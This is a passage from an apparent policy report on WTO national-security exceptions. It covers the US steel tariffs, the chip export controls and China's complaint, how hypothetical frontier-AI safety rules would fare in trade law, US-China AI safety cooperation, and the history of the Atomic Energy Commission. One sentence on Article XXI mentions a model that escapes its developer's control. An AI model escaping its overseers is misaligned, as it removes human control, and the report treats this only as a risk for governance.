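In January 2023 the United States appealed all five reports to the empty Appellate Body, so the rulings are not binding and the countries that won cannot get WTO permission to retaliate. The steel panels had also ruled that the safeguards agreement did not apply to the duties, which undercut the argument that several countries had used to justify retaliating early. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* doubted that Norway, Switzerland or Turkey would retaliate on the basis of an unadopted report, and pointed out that if they did nothing, the duties they had just proved unlawful would continue.

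The Biden administration defended the tariffs as firmly as its predecessor had. Its trade office said it would not "stand idly by" while Chinese overcapacity threatened American producers and national security, according to the South China Morning Post's *WTO rules against Donald Trump’s metal tariffs in challenge brought by China*.

An earlier dispute over steel tariffs ended differently. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed steel duties of up to 30% and defended them as safeguards, without mentioning security. The United States lost before a panel and again on appeal, the EU threatened duties on $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush withdrew the tariffs in December 2003. Alexander notes that by then Bush had given the industry time to restructure.

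The two cases differed in more than their legal ground. In 2003 the Appellate Body still worked, so the EU's threat had legal authority behind it. But the security claim probably made retreat harder, because a president who has called steel vital to the nation's defence cannot easily withdraw the tariffs when a trade panel objects. Maruyama and Wolff expect governments to refuse to back down in such cases, even when the security case is weak.

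Other states have adopted the same tactic. Maruyama and Wolff counted 15 appeals to the empty Appellate Body by January 2023. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, counts more than 30 by July 2026, over half of them filed by developing countries.

### Review in US courts

Importers have had little more success in American courts. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld fees that President Ford had placed on imported oil under Section 232. The Court held that the statute limited the president enough, since he could act only after a finding of a threat to national security and only as far as he judged necessary to remove it.

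Steel importers tried again after 2018, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power over trade. The Court of International Trade rejected the claim in 2019 because *Algonquin* bound it. Its judges conceded that a president could use the statute for ordinary trade policy, and that their limited review might not detect it. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2020.

In two later challenges, importers argued that once the statutory deadline for action had passed, the president could not double the duty on Turkish steel or extend the tariffs to products made from the metals, such as nails, without a new investigation. They won at trial but lost on appeal, in *Transpacific Steel* (2021) and *PrimeSource* (2023). The appeal court reasoned that the president may keep adjusting a plan he adopted in time if he is still pursuing its original aim.

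American judges therefore check whether the president followed the procedure and stayed within the statute, but not whether the threat is real. Because the first finding does not expire, a president can rely on it years later and act much faster than the first time.

### Higher rates and more products

President Trump did this when he returned to office in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* records the changes.

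| Date | Duties on steel and aluminium |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium |
| February 2025 | 25% on both |
| June 2025 | 50% on both |
| August 2025 | A wider range of goods pays duty on its metal content, including motorcycles and lawn mowers |
| April 2026 | 50% on commodity-grade metal and 25% on the full value of goods made substantially from it; no duty on hundreds of products with less than 15% metal |

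The 50% rate was still in force in November 2026, and an S&P Global analyst expected the steel duties to last at least eight more months (Santos 2026, *Mexico Steel Tariffs Seen Lasting 8+ Months*). The rate on British metal is 25%, and the administration has granted lower rates to some industrial equipment from the EU, Japan, South Korea and others.

The list of goods covered keeps growing. In August 2026 the Commerce Department asked for comments on adding 14 more types of product, including brass instruments, floor safes and fire extinguishers, according to the Korean article *Trump Widens Tariffs to Metal Derivative Products* (Seol, 2026). Section 232 duties now also cover cars, lorries, copper, timber, furniture, drugs, drones and semiconductors, and the government has opened investigations into six other types of product.

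The burden has fallen largely on friendly countries. China, whose overcapacity is the official reason for the metal duties, ships little raw steel or aluminium directly to the United States, though it supplies many of the finished goods now subject to duty. Canada was the largest foreign supplier of both metals in 2024. In September 2026, Canada's own duties took effect on $20 billion of American goods, including 50% on steel and aluminium, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Canada's Retaliatory Tariffs Take Effect*.

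### The campaign for a self-judging exception

The United States has also tried to change the rule under which it lost. It set out its position in papers of December 2024, December 2025 and March 2026. In the last, *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, it asks members to adopt an "authoritative interpretation" of the security exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property. Each state would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the required circumstances, such as an emergency, existed. A panel would only note in its report that the state had invoked the exception. If members agreed, a state could defend almost any rule on AI chips or models before the WTO simply by invoking the exception.

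The United States argues that litigation over essential security is "futile" because no finding will change a government's mind. Naidu objects that the proposed change would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy. Any state could formally claim this immunity, but only powerful states could sustain the claim against pressure from others. She also points out that the proposal needs the support of only three quarters of WTO members, whereas some other reforms need all of them. It could therefore pass in theory, but members nearly always decide by consensus and have shown little sign of voting on this.

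The March paper appeared days before trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. The meeting ended without an overall declaration or agreement on the ministers' main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* identifies customs duties on electronic transmissions as the main obstacle. The United States wanted a long extension of the ban on such duties, but Brazil would accept only a short one. A draft declaration on reform acknowledged that ministers "hold differing views on the challenges and solutions", according to the Third World Network. The conference chair hoped that members would adopt the draft in Geneva in May. The chair of the WTO's General Council opened a new phase of reform talks in late June, with dispute settlement handled separately, so the meaning of the exception remains unsettled.

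### Unreviewed claims with a price

Maruyama and Wolff, both former general counsels of the US trade office, propose a compromise. A state could invoke national security without review, but every member that lost trade as a result could immediately withdraw concessions of its own, for example by raising duties on the invoking state's goods. Trade lawyers call this rebalancing. Panels would no longer have to judge security claims, and governments would have a reason not to make them lightly.

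The idea has some support in the drafting history. The American delegate who explained the exception in 1947 also said that a member harmed by another state's use of the exception should still be able to seek redress. GATT later allowed "non-violation" complaints, in which a state argues that a lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it had bargained for, but governments have rarely brought them.

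The Biden administration's paper of December 2024 paired the self-judging exception with this remedy. The March 2026 paper does not mention the remedy, and *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether the Trump administration still accepts it. Without it, other states would give up review and get nothing in return.

Rebalancing favours large economies, since a small country that raises duties on American goods mostly hurts its own consumers. Naidu makes this point about WTO retaliation in general. Rebalancing also treats honest and dishonest security claims alike. A government that restricted exports of an AI model because it could help build a biological weapon would face the same retaliation as one that wanted to protect its chipmakers. There is also no settled way to calculate the harm to another country from losing access to such a model.

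### The effect on later security claims

The United States has taxed even trumpets on national security grounds, so other countries may be sceptical when it cites the same grounds to restrict a dangerous AI model. Alexander argues that the tariffs have already damaged American credibility, and quotes a Norwegian foreign minister who warned of this in 2018. The United States also defended the steel duties weakly and late, which prompted the panels to set out a demanding definition of an emergency. Other panels need not follow that definition, but a state defending an AI safety rule will now have to explain why they should not follow it.

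The United States replies that outsiders' opinions hardly matter, because states will never let outsiders judge their security claims. History offers some support for this. During the Falklands War in 1982, the European Economic Community told other GATT members that its ban on Argentine goods required "neither notification, justification, nor approval". A panel considered the American embargo on Nicaragua in the 1980s, but its terms barred it from examining the security claim.

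But states sometimes back down when others find a claim absurd. In 1975 Sweden limited imports of shoes and boots, arguing that it needed a minimum level of domestic production in case of war. Other governments called this a pretext for protecting jobs, and Sweden eventually withdrew the limits under political pressure, without any ruling.

The reply also suits tariffs better than AI safety rules. A tariff takes effect at the border whether or not anyone abroad believes the reason for it. A rule to keep a dangerous model away from hostile groups works badly if other countries host similar models without safeguards or refuse to share their own test results. Such a rule needs foreign governments to believe the warning, and no change to Article XXI can make them believe it.

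There is little evidence, though, that the steel tariffs have made other countries less willing to cooperate with the United States in this way. Japan and the Netherlands, whose steelmakers had paid the duties, adopted their own controls on chip-making equipment in 2023, in line with American policy. Both governments had their own reasons to worry about where that equipment went, and they seem to have judged the security claim about chips separately from the one about steel.

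## US chip export controls and the test a frontier AI rule would face

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the chip controls that Japan and the Netherlands later followed. The rule was meant to keep the most advanced chips, and the means of making them, out of China. Developers need such chips to train frontier models. China complained to the WTO within ten weeks, and the two sides' arguments are the best available guide to how a security rule on AI models would fare at the WTO.

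### What the controls cover and why

*Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) describes three parts of the US chip export rule. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send certain advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment to China. It stopped American companies and individuals from freely helping Chinese chip factories, even with civilian products. It also covered goods that other countries made with American technology, so a chip from a factory in Taiwan could need a licence from Washington. Officials would refuse licence applications by default.

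The department needed no new legislation, and it made the rule "interim final", so it took effect before the public had commented. China alleges that, before publishing the requirement, officials told some chip companies to apply for licences. The department can do this with an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. But the main rule was public, so buyers could at least see which products it covered.

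*The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) collects several reasons officials gave for the controls. A Commerce official said in October 2022 that China was using its computing power to track its own citizens and modernise its armed forces. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a "national security imperative". In 2023 he said American controls focused on "a narrow slice of technology" and on a few countries that meant to challenge the United States militarily. Article XXI obviously covers weakening a rival's army, but it does not obviously cover protecting human rights or staying ahead in technology.

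Washington extended the controls in October 2023 and December 2024. In November 2026 it announced that data centres anywhere in the world will need a US licence to provide large volumes of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and several other countries, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). Chinese companies that cannot buy the chips will therefore also struggle to rent them abroad.

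### China's complaint

China requested WTO consultations on 12 December 2022 (DS615). Its commerce ministry called legal action "a necessary way to address our concerns", *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* reports. In the complaint, China says that the American control list covers about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements, and that exporters may have to go through 29 steps to comply. China argues that the real aim is to preserve an American lead, and it can cite the Export Control Reform Act, whose statement of policy includes keeping US leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. In the steel cases, too, officials had written for a domestic audience and given the other side evidence.

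The United States agreed to consultations but replied in January 2023 that national security questions are "political matters not susceptible to review" at the WTO. It let Taiwan join but refused Russia's request. In its letter to Taiwan, USTR noted that Taiwan's chip industry earned 26% of global semiconductor revenue in 2021.

China added grievances to its complaint twice in 2023 and again in January 2025. It could have asked for a panel as early as February 2023, but Jaffe reports that the case has not reached one. China has not explained the delay. A victory would probably achieve little, since the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. China also restricts exports on security grounds, so a ruling that narrowed the exception would bind China too, at least politically.

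### Do export licences break trade rules?

Article XXI matters only if the controls break some other rule. China relies mainly on two GATT articles. Article I requires a member to treat exports to one member as favourably as like exports to another. Article XI forbids restrictions on exports, including those imposed through "export licences". The text seems to favour China on both points, since the United States applies stricter licensing to exports to China than to exports to its allies, with a presumption of refusal.

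Yet no WTO or GATT ruling has settled whether a security-based export control breaks either article. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against Eastern Europe. GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with only Czechoslovakia in favour. They declined to examine Article I and went straight to the security exception, as Cuba's and Pakistan's delegates had urged. South Korea challenged Japanese controls on chipmaking chemicals in 2019 but withdrew the case in 2023, before any ruling.

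The United States could argue that "export licences" in Article XI means licences that share out a quota, but two rulings make this difficult. In 1988 a panel found that Japan's licensing of chip exports was a restriction because it was not automatic and caused delays of up to three months. In 1999 another panel held that any discretionary import licence is by its nature a restriction. WTO members must also notify and justify every quantitative restriction, and the WTO's guide lists Article XXI among the possible justifications. Jaffe reads this as a sign that Article XI covers security controls. That seems right, because a member would not need to justify a measure that broke no rule.

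He still calls the question close, partly because governments have tolerated such controls since the 1940s. A later panel ruling, on Chinese raw materials, also gives the US position some support. The panel accepted that a government may use licences to carry out a restriction that an exception already justifies, as long as officials do not have unlimited discretion to refuse them. On that view, the outcome again depends on Article XXI.

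### "Supplying a military establishment"

The emergency clause, which Russia used successfully, would be a risky defence for the chip controls after the 2022 rulings against the United States. Jaffe therefore advises the United States to rely on Article XXI(b)(ii), which covers trade in "arms, ammunition and implements of war" and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. A government can use this clause in peacetime. The panel in the Hong Kong case observed that the clause refers to an area of action, not the seriousness of a situation. No panel has yet applied the clause.

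A chip designed for a missile might count as an implement of war, but most of the disputed chips are dual-use, meaning civilians and armed forces can both use them. The same processor can train a customer service chatbot or a system that picks out targets. Such chips have to fall under the second half of the clause, which requires that they be traded "for the purpose of" supplying a military establishment.

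The negotiators in 1947 argued over how broad the clause should be. Harold Neff of the US War Department proposed the words "directly or indirectly", but his own delegation voted them down on the grounds that other countries would abuse them. Australia then asked for an exception covering a country's long-term plans for defence or security. The American delegate objected that one could "restrict almost anything in the world on that ground", and Canada agreed. The negotiators restored Neff's words instead. Australia asked whether the clause would cover iron ore that went first to an ordinary smelter and later to a foreign army. The American delegate said it would if the exporting country was satisfied that the purpose of the transaction was to supply the army.

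Svetlicinii and Su derive a "purpose test" from this history. A government must show that the trade serves to supply a military, not merely that a military could use the goods. It must also have had reason to believe this when it acted. They would apply the test first when officials add an item to the control list, where evidence of possible military use would be enough, and again when officials decide on a particular shipment.

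The United States can point out that China's government encourages private companies to supply its armed forces directly. It can also cite a January 2024 Reuters report that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. Jaffe thinks this evidence makes it likely that the clause covers even ordinary commercial chips. But the rule applies to buyers throughout China, most of whom are not buying for the army, and the American drafters told each other in 1947 that the clause would cover only shipments whose end purpose was to supply a military. The US could reply that it cannot tell military shipments from civilian ones, because a civilian buyer can pass chips on or rent out their computing power. This is a good practical argument, but it comes close to extending the clause to any shipment that could end up supplying a military, whatever its purpose.

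A panel might accept even a weak claim of military purpose, because evidence of purpose is so hard to obtain. In the 1949 dispute, the United States described an order for ball bearings that the buyer said were for farm machinery, but American experts judged from their size and precision that they were for aircraft. The United States also refused to name the goods it considered most strategic, saying this would harm its security, and Article XXI(a) gives every member the right to withhold such information. Svetlicinii and Su expect panels to settle for proof that an item could have a military use, in which case the purpose test would rule out very few restrictions.

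The other official aims fit the clause badly, even if a panel reads it generously. Controls that keep chips from being used in police surveillance do not concern military supply unless the armed forces carry out the abuses. A policy of staying ahead in technology resembles the long-term plans that the United States itself rejected in 1947. A government that wants to use this clause for an AI rule would have a stronger case if it named a military user and left out industrial leadership as a goal.

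### Is an AI model a good or a service?

Chips are plainly goods, but AI can cross a border in several forms. A robot with a model inside is a good. Paid access to a model on a foreign server is a service, and so is rented computing power. Model weights are harder to classify because a company could ship them on a drive or let the customer download them, and WTO members have never agreed whether a download is a good or a service.

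The existing rulings do not help much. In *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Shang and Du describe how WTO judges in a dispute about aircraft subsidies called shared scientific information and rights over data "non-monetary resources" without saying whether they were goods or services. A later panel in the same dispute held that patents and data rights could not be goods because they are intangible, but the Appellate Body rejected this. The judges could leave the question open because the subsidy rule at issue applies to both goods and services, but a panel on AI export controls might have to answer it.

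The GATT bans restrictions on exporting any good, but the GATS has no such general ban for services. The GATS requires members to treat services and suppliers from different member countries equally. Its duties on market access and on equal treatment with domestic firms apply only in sectors that a member has agreed to open. Shang and Du suggest that export limits on AI services might break these duties. The wording makes that doubtful, because the duties protect foreign suppliers, and a government that stops its own companies from serving customers abroad is not restricting a foreign supplier. China's only GATS claim in the chip dispute concerns how officials administer their rules. A government may therefore have more freedom to cut off foreign access to a model than to block exports of the chips used to train it.

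### Three invented measures

Suppose a government that fears the misuse of frontier models considers three measures:

- a licence requirement for sending model weights abroad;
- a ban on imports of AI services from countries that have no AI safety rules;
- a duty to test every frontier model before release, whether the developer is domestic or foreign.

| | Licence for weights | Import ban | Equal testing duty |
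|---|---|---|---|
| Good or service? | Unsettled for a download | Service | Usually a service |
| Rule at risk | The ban on export restrictions, if weights are goods | Equal treatment of trading partners, and market access where promised | Probably none |
| Nuclear materials clause | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not needed |
| Military supply clause | Met for military buyers only | Not met | Not needed |
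| Emergency clause | Met only in a grave crisis between states | Not met by the lack of safety rules alone | Not needed |

If the government refuses a licence to export model weights because the buyer works for a foreign army, the military supply clause offers a reasonable defence. The government might also stop all foreign customers from obtaining a domestic firm's weights because tests show that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The clause seems not to cover that ban, because the government fears terrorists and criminals, who are not a military establishment. Svetlicinii and Su similarly place AI and cybersecurity outside the clause unless a military uses the AI.

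The emergency clause fits this case no better. It requires an emergency in *international relations*, and here no foreign state has done anything. The 2022 panels held that a purely domestic problem does not qualify. If a hostile state stole the weights, the resulting crisis might count, but the licence would already have failed. The clause covers only what a government does during an emergency, whereas a safety rule is meant to prevent one. Oddly, a government could therefore more easily defend a ban on ordinary chips for a rival's army than a ban on exporting a model that might help kill millions of people.

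Paragraph (c) of Article XXI might help justify an AI rule aimed at biological weapons. It covers duties under the United Nations Charter, and Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Some scholars have suggested that Japan could have defended its chemical controls on this basis. No panel has interpreted the paragraph, and it would not obviously cover cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. A government could also invoke the general exceptions for human life and health, but their tests are stricter.

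The poor fit matters only when a rule restricts trade. A government that orders a domestic firm to test, secure or withdraw its own model does not disadvantage foreign suppliers, so it needs no treaty defence. It may need one when it blocks foreign customers, as the United States did in its June 2026 export order covering two Claude models.

The import ban treats foreign suppliers differently by country. Shang and Du suggest that consumers may regard safe and unsafe AI as different products, in which case unequal treatment would not break the rules. But the ban depends on the developer's country, not on the model, so it would shut out a careful developer from a country without a safety law and admit a careless one from a country that has such a law. The ban would also break any promise the government has made to open its market for the service.

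The security exception is unlikely to cover the ban. The imported service does not supply a foreign army, and a country's lack of an AI law is not in itself an emergency. The ban would probably also affect many friendly states, as the steel duties did. Shang and Du are more optimistic about AI sanctions. They argued that the dispute over Hong Kong was probably serious enough to count as an emergency, but the panel in the Hong Kong origin-marking case later found that it was not. They also think a government could defend such sanctions under the general exception for protecting public morals.

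This measure resembles a proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) for an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting common standards of AI oversight. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. The proposal is partly modelled on aviation, where an international body audits how well each state oversees its airlines.

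Members would still treat countries unequally under certification, so the legal difficulty would remain, but the inequality would be easier to defend. The GATS lets a member recognise another country's certificates if it gives other countries a fair chance to show that they qualify too. An uncertified state could gain access by changing its laws, whereas China cannot escape the chip controls by adopting better AI safety rules. Defending the scheme on national security grounds would weaken this advantage, because it would suggest that members really objected to the country rather than to its oversight. The scheme would also need standards that rivals accept, and a state outside it might see the certifying body as a club of competitors.

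The third measure, the equal testing duty, may need no exception because it does not favour one foreign country over another, or domestic developers over foreign ones, and does not limit imports. For AI inside a physical product, the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade would also apply. Under that agreement, national security is a legitimate aim for a product rule, but the rule must restrict trade no more than necessary.

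A rule worded the same for domestic and foreign developers can still breach WTO law if it worsens the conditions of competition for foreign ones. Suppose an intelligence agency runs the tests, insists on seeing the weights, and deals only with staff who hold a domestic security clearance. A foreign developer might be unable to comply, or its own government might forbid it to. The duty would then discriminate in practice, and the government imposing it would have to look for an exception. A civilian tester with published criteria is much less likely to cause this problem. A government can still tell voters that the duty protects national security, since the reason it gives the public does not determine which treaty defence it needs.

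### What the controls did to trust

Chinese officials have rejected the American explanation from the start. In 2024 the commerce ministry said the United States had "pan-securitized" its export controls, a word close to the scholars' term "securitization". In June 2026, after Washington moved to close what it called loopholes, a ministry spokesperson said the United States had repeatedly abused export controls "in the name of national security", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). China responded to the computing power rule that November by calling it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports. It also promised countermeasures.

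China has retaliated before. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals have military and high-technology uses. The two governments then began to bargain over their controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on listed foreign organisations to any company at least half owned by them. In November it suspended that extension for a year, and China eased some of its mineral controls in return.

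Suspending a security rule as part of a trade deal makes the rule look like leverage. The United States could answer that it needs the minerals for its own defence, and that it suspended only the ownership rule, not the chip controls themselves. A WTO panel would probably not object, because it lets the state decide whether a measure is necessary. A Chinese official may be more sceptical when deciding whether to believe an American warning about a dangerous AI model.

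The United States and China held talks about AI safety despite the controls. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, record that Presidents Biden and Xi first put AI on a summit agenda in 2023, a year after the chip rule. Officials held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

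But governments cooperated much less than universities and companies did, and Bucknall and colleagues say that the chip controls affected cooperation on AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, blames export controls and "technological blockades" for shrinking the room for cooperation and making countries less willing to join global AI governance. It doesn't measure the effect. The US and Chinese governments also disagreed about Taiwan, trade and much else, so nobody can say how many more talks they would have held without the controls.

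### What rivals can still share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both sides gained if neither had an accident.

Bucknall and colleagues ask where AI safety research offers similar opportunities. They rate four areas of research by the risk that joint work would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to sabotage something. Their ratings are expert judgements, not experimental results, but the reasoning is specific enough to check.

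They consider verification methods, such as a way to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model, one of the two better areas. Such a method can be limited to checking a claim the other side has already made, so it need not reveal anything new. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector in a data centre may still learn about its security, and a partner could hide a flaw in the verification tool that lets it cheat. The authors suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

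The other promising area is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights. These mostly contain what both sides already know. Countries may try to shape a standard to favour their own companies, but this is a familiar problem in international standard-setting.

Shared infrastructure is harder. A computing cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model, and a partner could plant a hidden weakness in shared software. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, can be harder still. Testers use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and a rival could use them to improve its own models. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid may also reveal how the grid is protected. Tests for false or biased answers are far less risky.

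These judgements suggest a drawback of basing a testing duty on national security. Officials who justify the duty this way will concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, where they have most reason to keep their methods from a rival. But the rival's developers may be building models with the same dangers and testing them less well. Washington and Beijing could still agree on how to report an incident or confirm the size of a training run without showing each other their most sensitive tests.

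## The US Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1974

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated nuclear technology on security grounds from 1946 to 1974. Its record shows how such regulation can affect safety over decades, whereas the American chip controls are only four years old. The AEC made nuclear weapons, kept knowledge of the atom secret and, from 1954, promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. It kept bomb material under tight control but judged the dangers of its own work poorly.

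### Civilian control with a military purpose

Congress took most of a year after Hiroshima to decide who should control atomic energy. In October 1945 President Truman backed a bill by Representative May and Senator Johnson. It stalled in the Senate because some clauses appeared to give the military indirect influence, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that December, and Truman signed a compromise on 1 August 1946.

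The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Army's wartime bomb project to five civilian commissioners, whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. It listed public welfare, free competition and world peace as goals, but ranked them all below "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security".

The armed forces also kept a formal role. An officer had to head the AEC's Division of Military Application. A Military Liaison Committee decided for itself which matters had military uses, and the AEC had to consult it on all of them. If the committee objected to a decision, the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy could take the dispute to the president. Civilian control later weakened further. According to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military held nearly every American nuclear weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward. It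 still needed presidential authority to use one.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Previous owners lost title to their material and received compensation. Researchers and doctors could borrow material in amounts too small for a weapon, but the AEC had to take it back from borrowers who ignored its safety standards. The law therefore addressed safety from the start, but no outside regulator checked the AEC's own plants.

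### Secret from the moment it exists

According to *Security Classification of Information*, the act was also the first American statute to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Under the act, information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using such material for power was "Restricted Data" unless the AEC decided that publication was safe. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the start, whereas other information normally becomes secret only when an official decides that releasing it would do harm.

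The rule could even apply to people who had no access to secret documents. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing one such writer's article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case months later, after other publications printed similar material.

Under the act, AEC research contracts could not stop scientists from publishing anything that the law did not forbid. But officials had little reason to release information, since they could be blamed for a harmful disclosure and hardly anyone would notice if they kept a harmless fact secret.

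Secrecy also hurt allies. Britain and Canada had contributed people and technology to the wartime project, but the act cut them off from the results. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a substantial rift with Britain, which tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952.

### Promoter and regulator

The AEC's secrecy kept private companies out of nuclear power until 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, attributes both the exclusion and its end to Cold War worries. The United States did not urgently need the electricity, but officials feared that the Soviet Union would build power reactors first and win over other countries with them. One commissioner warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race".

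The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence. It gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency. The AEC put weapons and promotion first, which gradually damaged its credibility on safety.

The AEC's leaders believed they were giving safety enough attention, since they knew that a serious accident could destroy the industry. But they were at least as worried about scaring off investors. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

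Reactor technology was too new for general standards, so the AEC judged each application separately. A company could start building once it gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and engineers could settle the remaining questions during construction. The company needed a second licence to load fuel and start the reactor. By then it had spent most of the money, which must have made it harder for the AEC to refuse.

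In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an experimental design, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC granted the permit despite its outside safety experts' reservations, and at first kept their report from the public. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC.

Congress was a more effective check than the courts. In 1957 it made the expert committee permanent and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports and hold public hearings on reactor licences. In 1966 part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted without harming anyone nearby.

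### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The AEC had even less outside supervision when it tested weapons. It was responsible for the test schedule, the radiation measurements and the public statements. Between 1951 and 1962 it set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada, while telling people downwind that they were in no danger.

In the spring and summer of 1953 more than 4,000 sheep died after grazing downwind of the tests. The AEC announced the following January that radiation was not the cause. Ranchers sued for compensation and lost in 1956, after a trial in which the government controlled most of the evidence. In 1982 the same judge concluded that the government had deceived his court, in part by withholding information. An appeal court disagreed and overturned that ruling, so the legal question of fraud went the government's way. But the ranchers had plainly been unable to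 check the AEC's account when it mattered. (The framework for testing AI models under Executive Order 14409 is likewise unpublished.)

The AEC was also slow to recognise the danger of radioactive iodine, which children consumed in milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass. Its monitors mainly measured radiation from outside the body. Harold Knapp, an AEC scientist, calculated in the early 1960s that small children in St George, Utah, might have received far higher thyroid doses than the agency had assumed. Officials responsible for test safety objected to his study, and the AEC released it in 1963 only after a review.

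In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 thyroid cancers across the United States. The range is wide because doses are hard to reconstruct decades later. Most thyroid cancers are treatable, but families could have switched to powdered or stored milk if someone had warned them.

### Critics inside the laboratories

Like Knapp, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin were insiders who ran into trouble. They worked at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, which also designed weapons. In 1969 they began to argue that the legal limit on public exposure to radiation was much too high. They eventually estimated that 32,000 more people would die of cancer each year if the whole population received the permitted average dose.

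The AEC replied, correctly, that reactors exposed people to only a tiny fraction of that dose. Tamplin lost most of his staff and Gofman lost funding. Both called this retaliation, which the AEC denied. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee put the figure at 3,000 to 15,000 deaths, well below theirs but still large. By then the AEC had proposed to hold exposure near ordinary reactors to about a hundredth of the old limit. Gofman and Tamplin had probably exaggerated the risk, but they were right that the limit could be much lower.

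The next dispute concerned the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor if it lost its water. At AEC hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the agency's own laboratories said they doubted the calculations behind its rules. The AEC tightened the rules at the end of 1973. Alvin Weinberg, who had pressed for more attention to safety as director of the Oak Ridge laboratory, lost that post the same year.

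### The 1974 split

Congress finally separated promotion from regulation in the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of civilian reactors. Research and weapons went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One reason for the split was distrust of the AEC. Another was the 1973 oil crisis, which made politicians want an agency that would work on every source of energy.

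Congress took 20 years to correct a conflict of interest that was visible by 1956, and it corrected only half of it, because the Department of Energy went on setting safety rules for its own weapons plants.

Devanney, in *conflict of interest yes please*, doubts that the split was an improvement. He points out that AEC-era plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated and harmed no member of the public. The NRC, unlike the AEC, has to focus solely on safety. The worry is reasonable, since a regulator responsible only for safety gets the blame for accidents but no credit for the power it allows.

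Civilian reactors had a good record, but that does not excuse the Nevada weapons tests. Reactor builders had to satisfy licensing staff and outside experts and, after 1957, face public hearings. The AEC's weapons testers faced no comparable review, and they did far more damage to public health.

### What the AEC achieved

The AEC did well at the task Congress ranked first. The Department of Energy's history of the agency credits it with advanced nuclear weapons, a fleet of nuclear submarines and surface ships, and wide use of nuclear science in medicine and industry. Because the government owned the fissionable material, no private group could simply buy enough for a bomb.

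Controlling material worked better than controlling knowledge. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Soviet spies penetrated the wartime project, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

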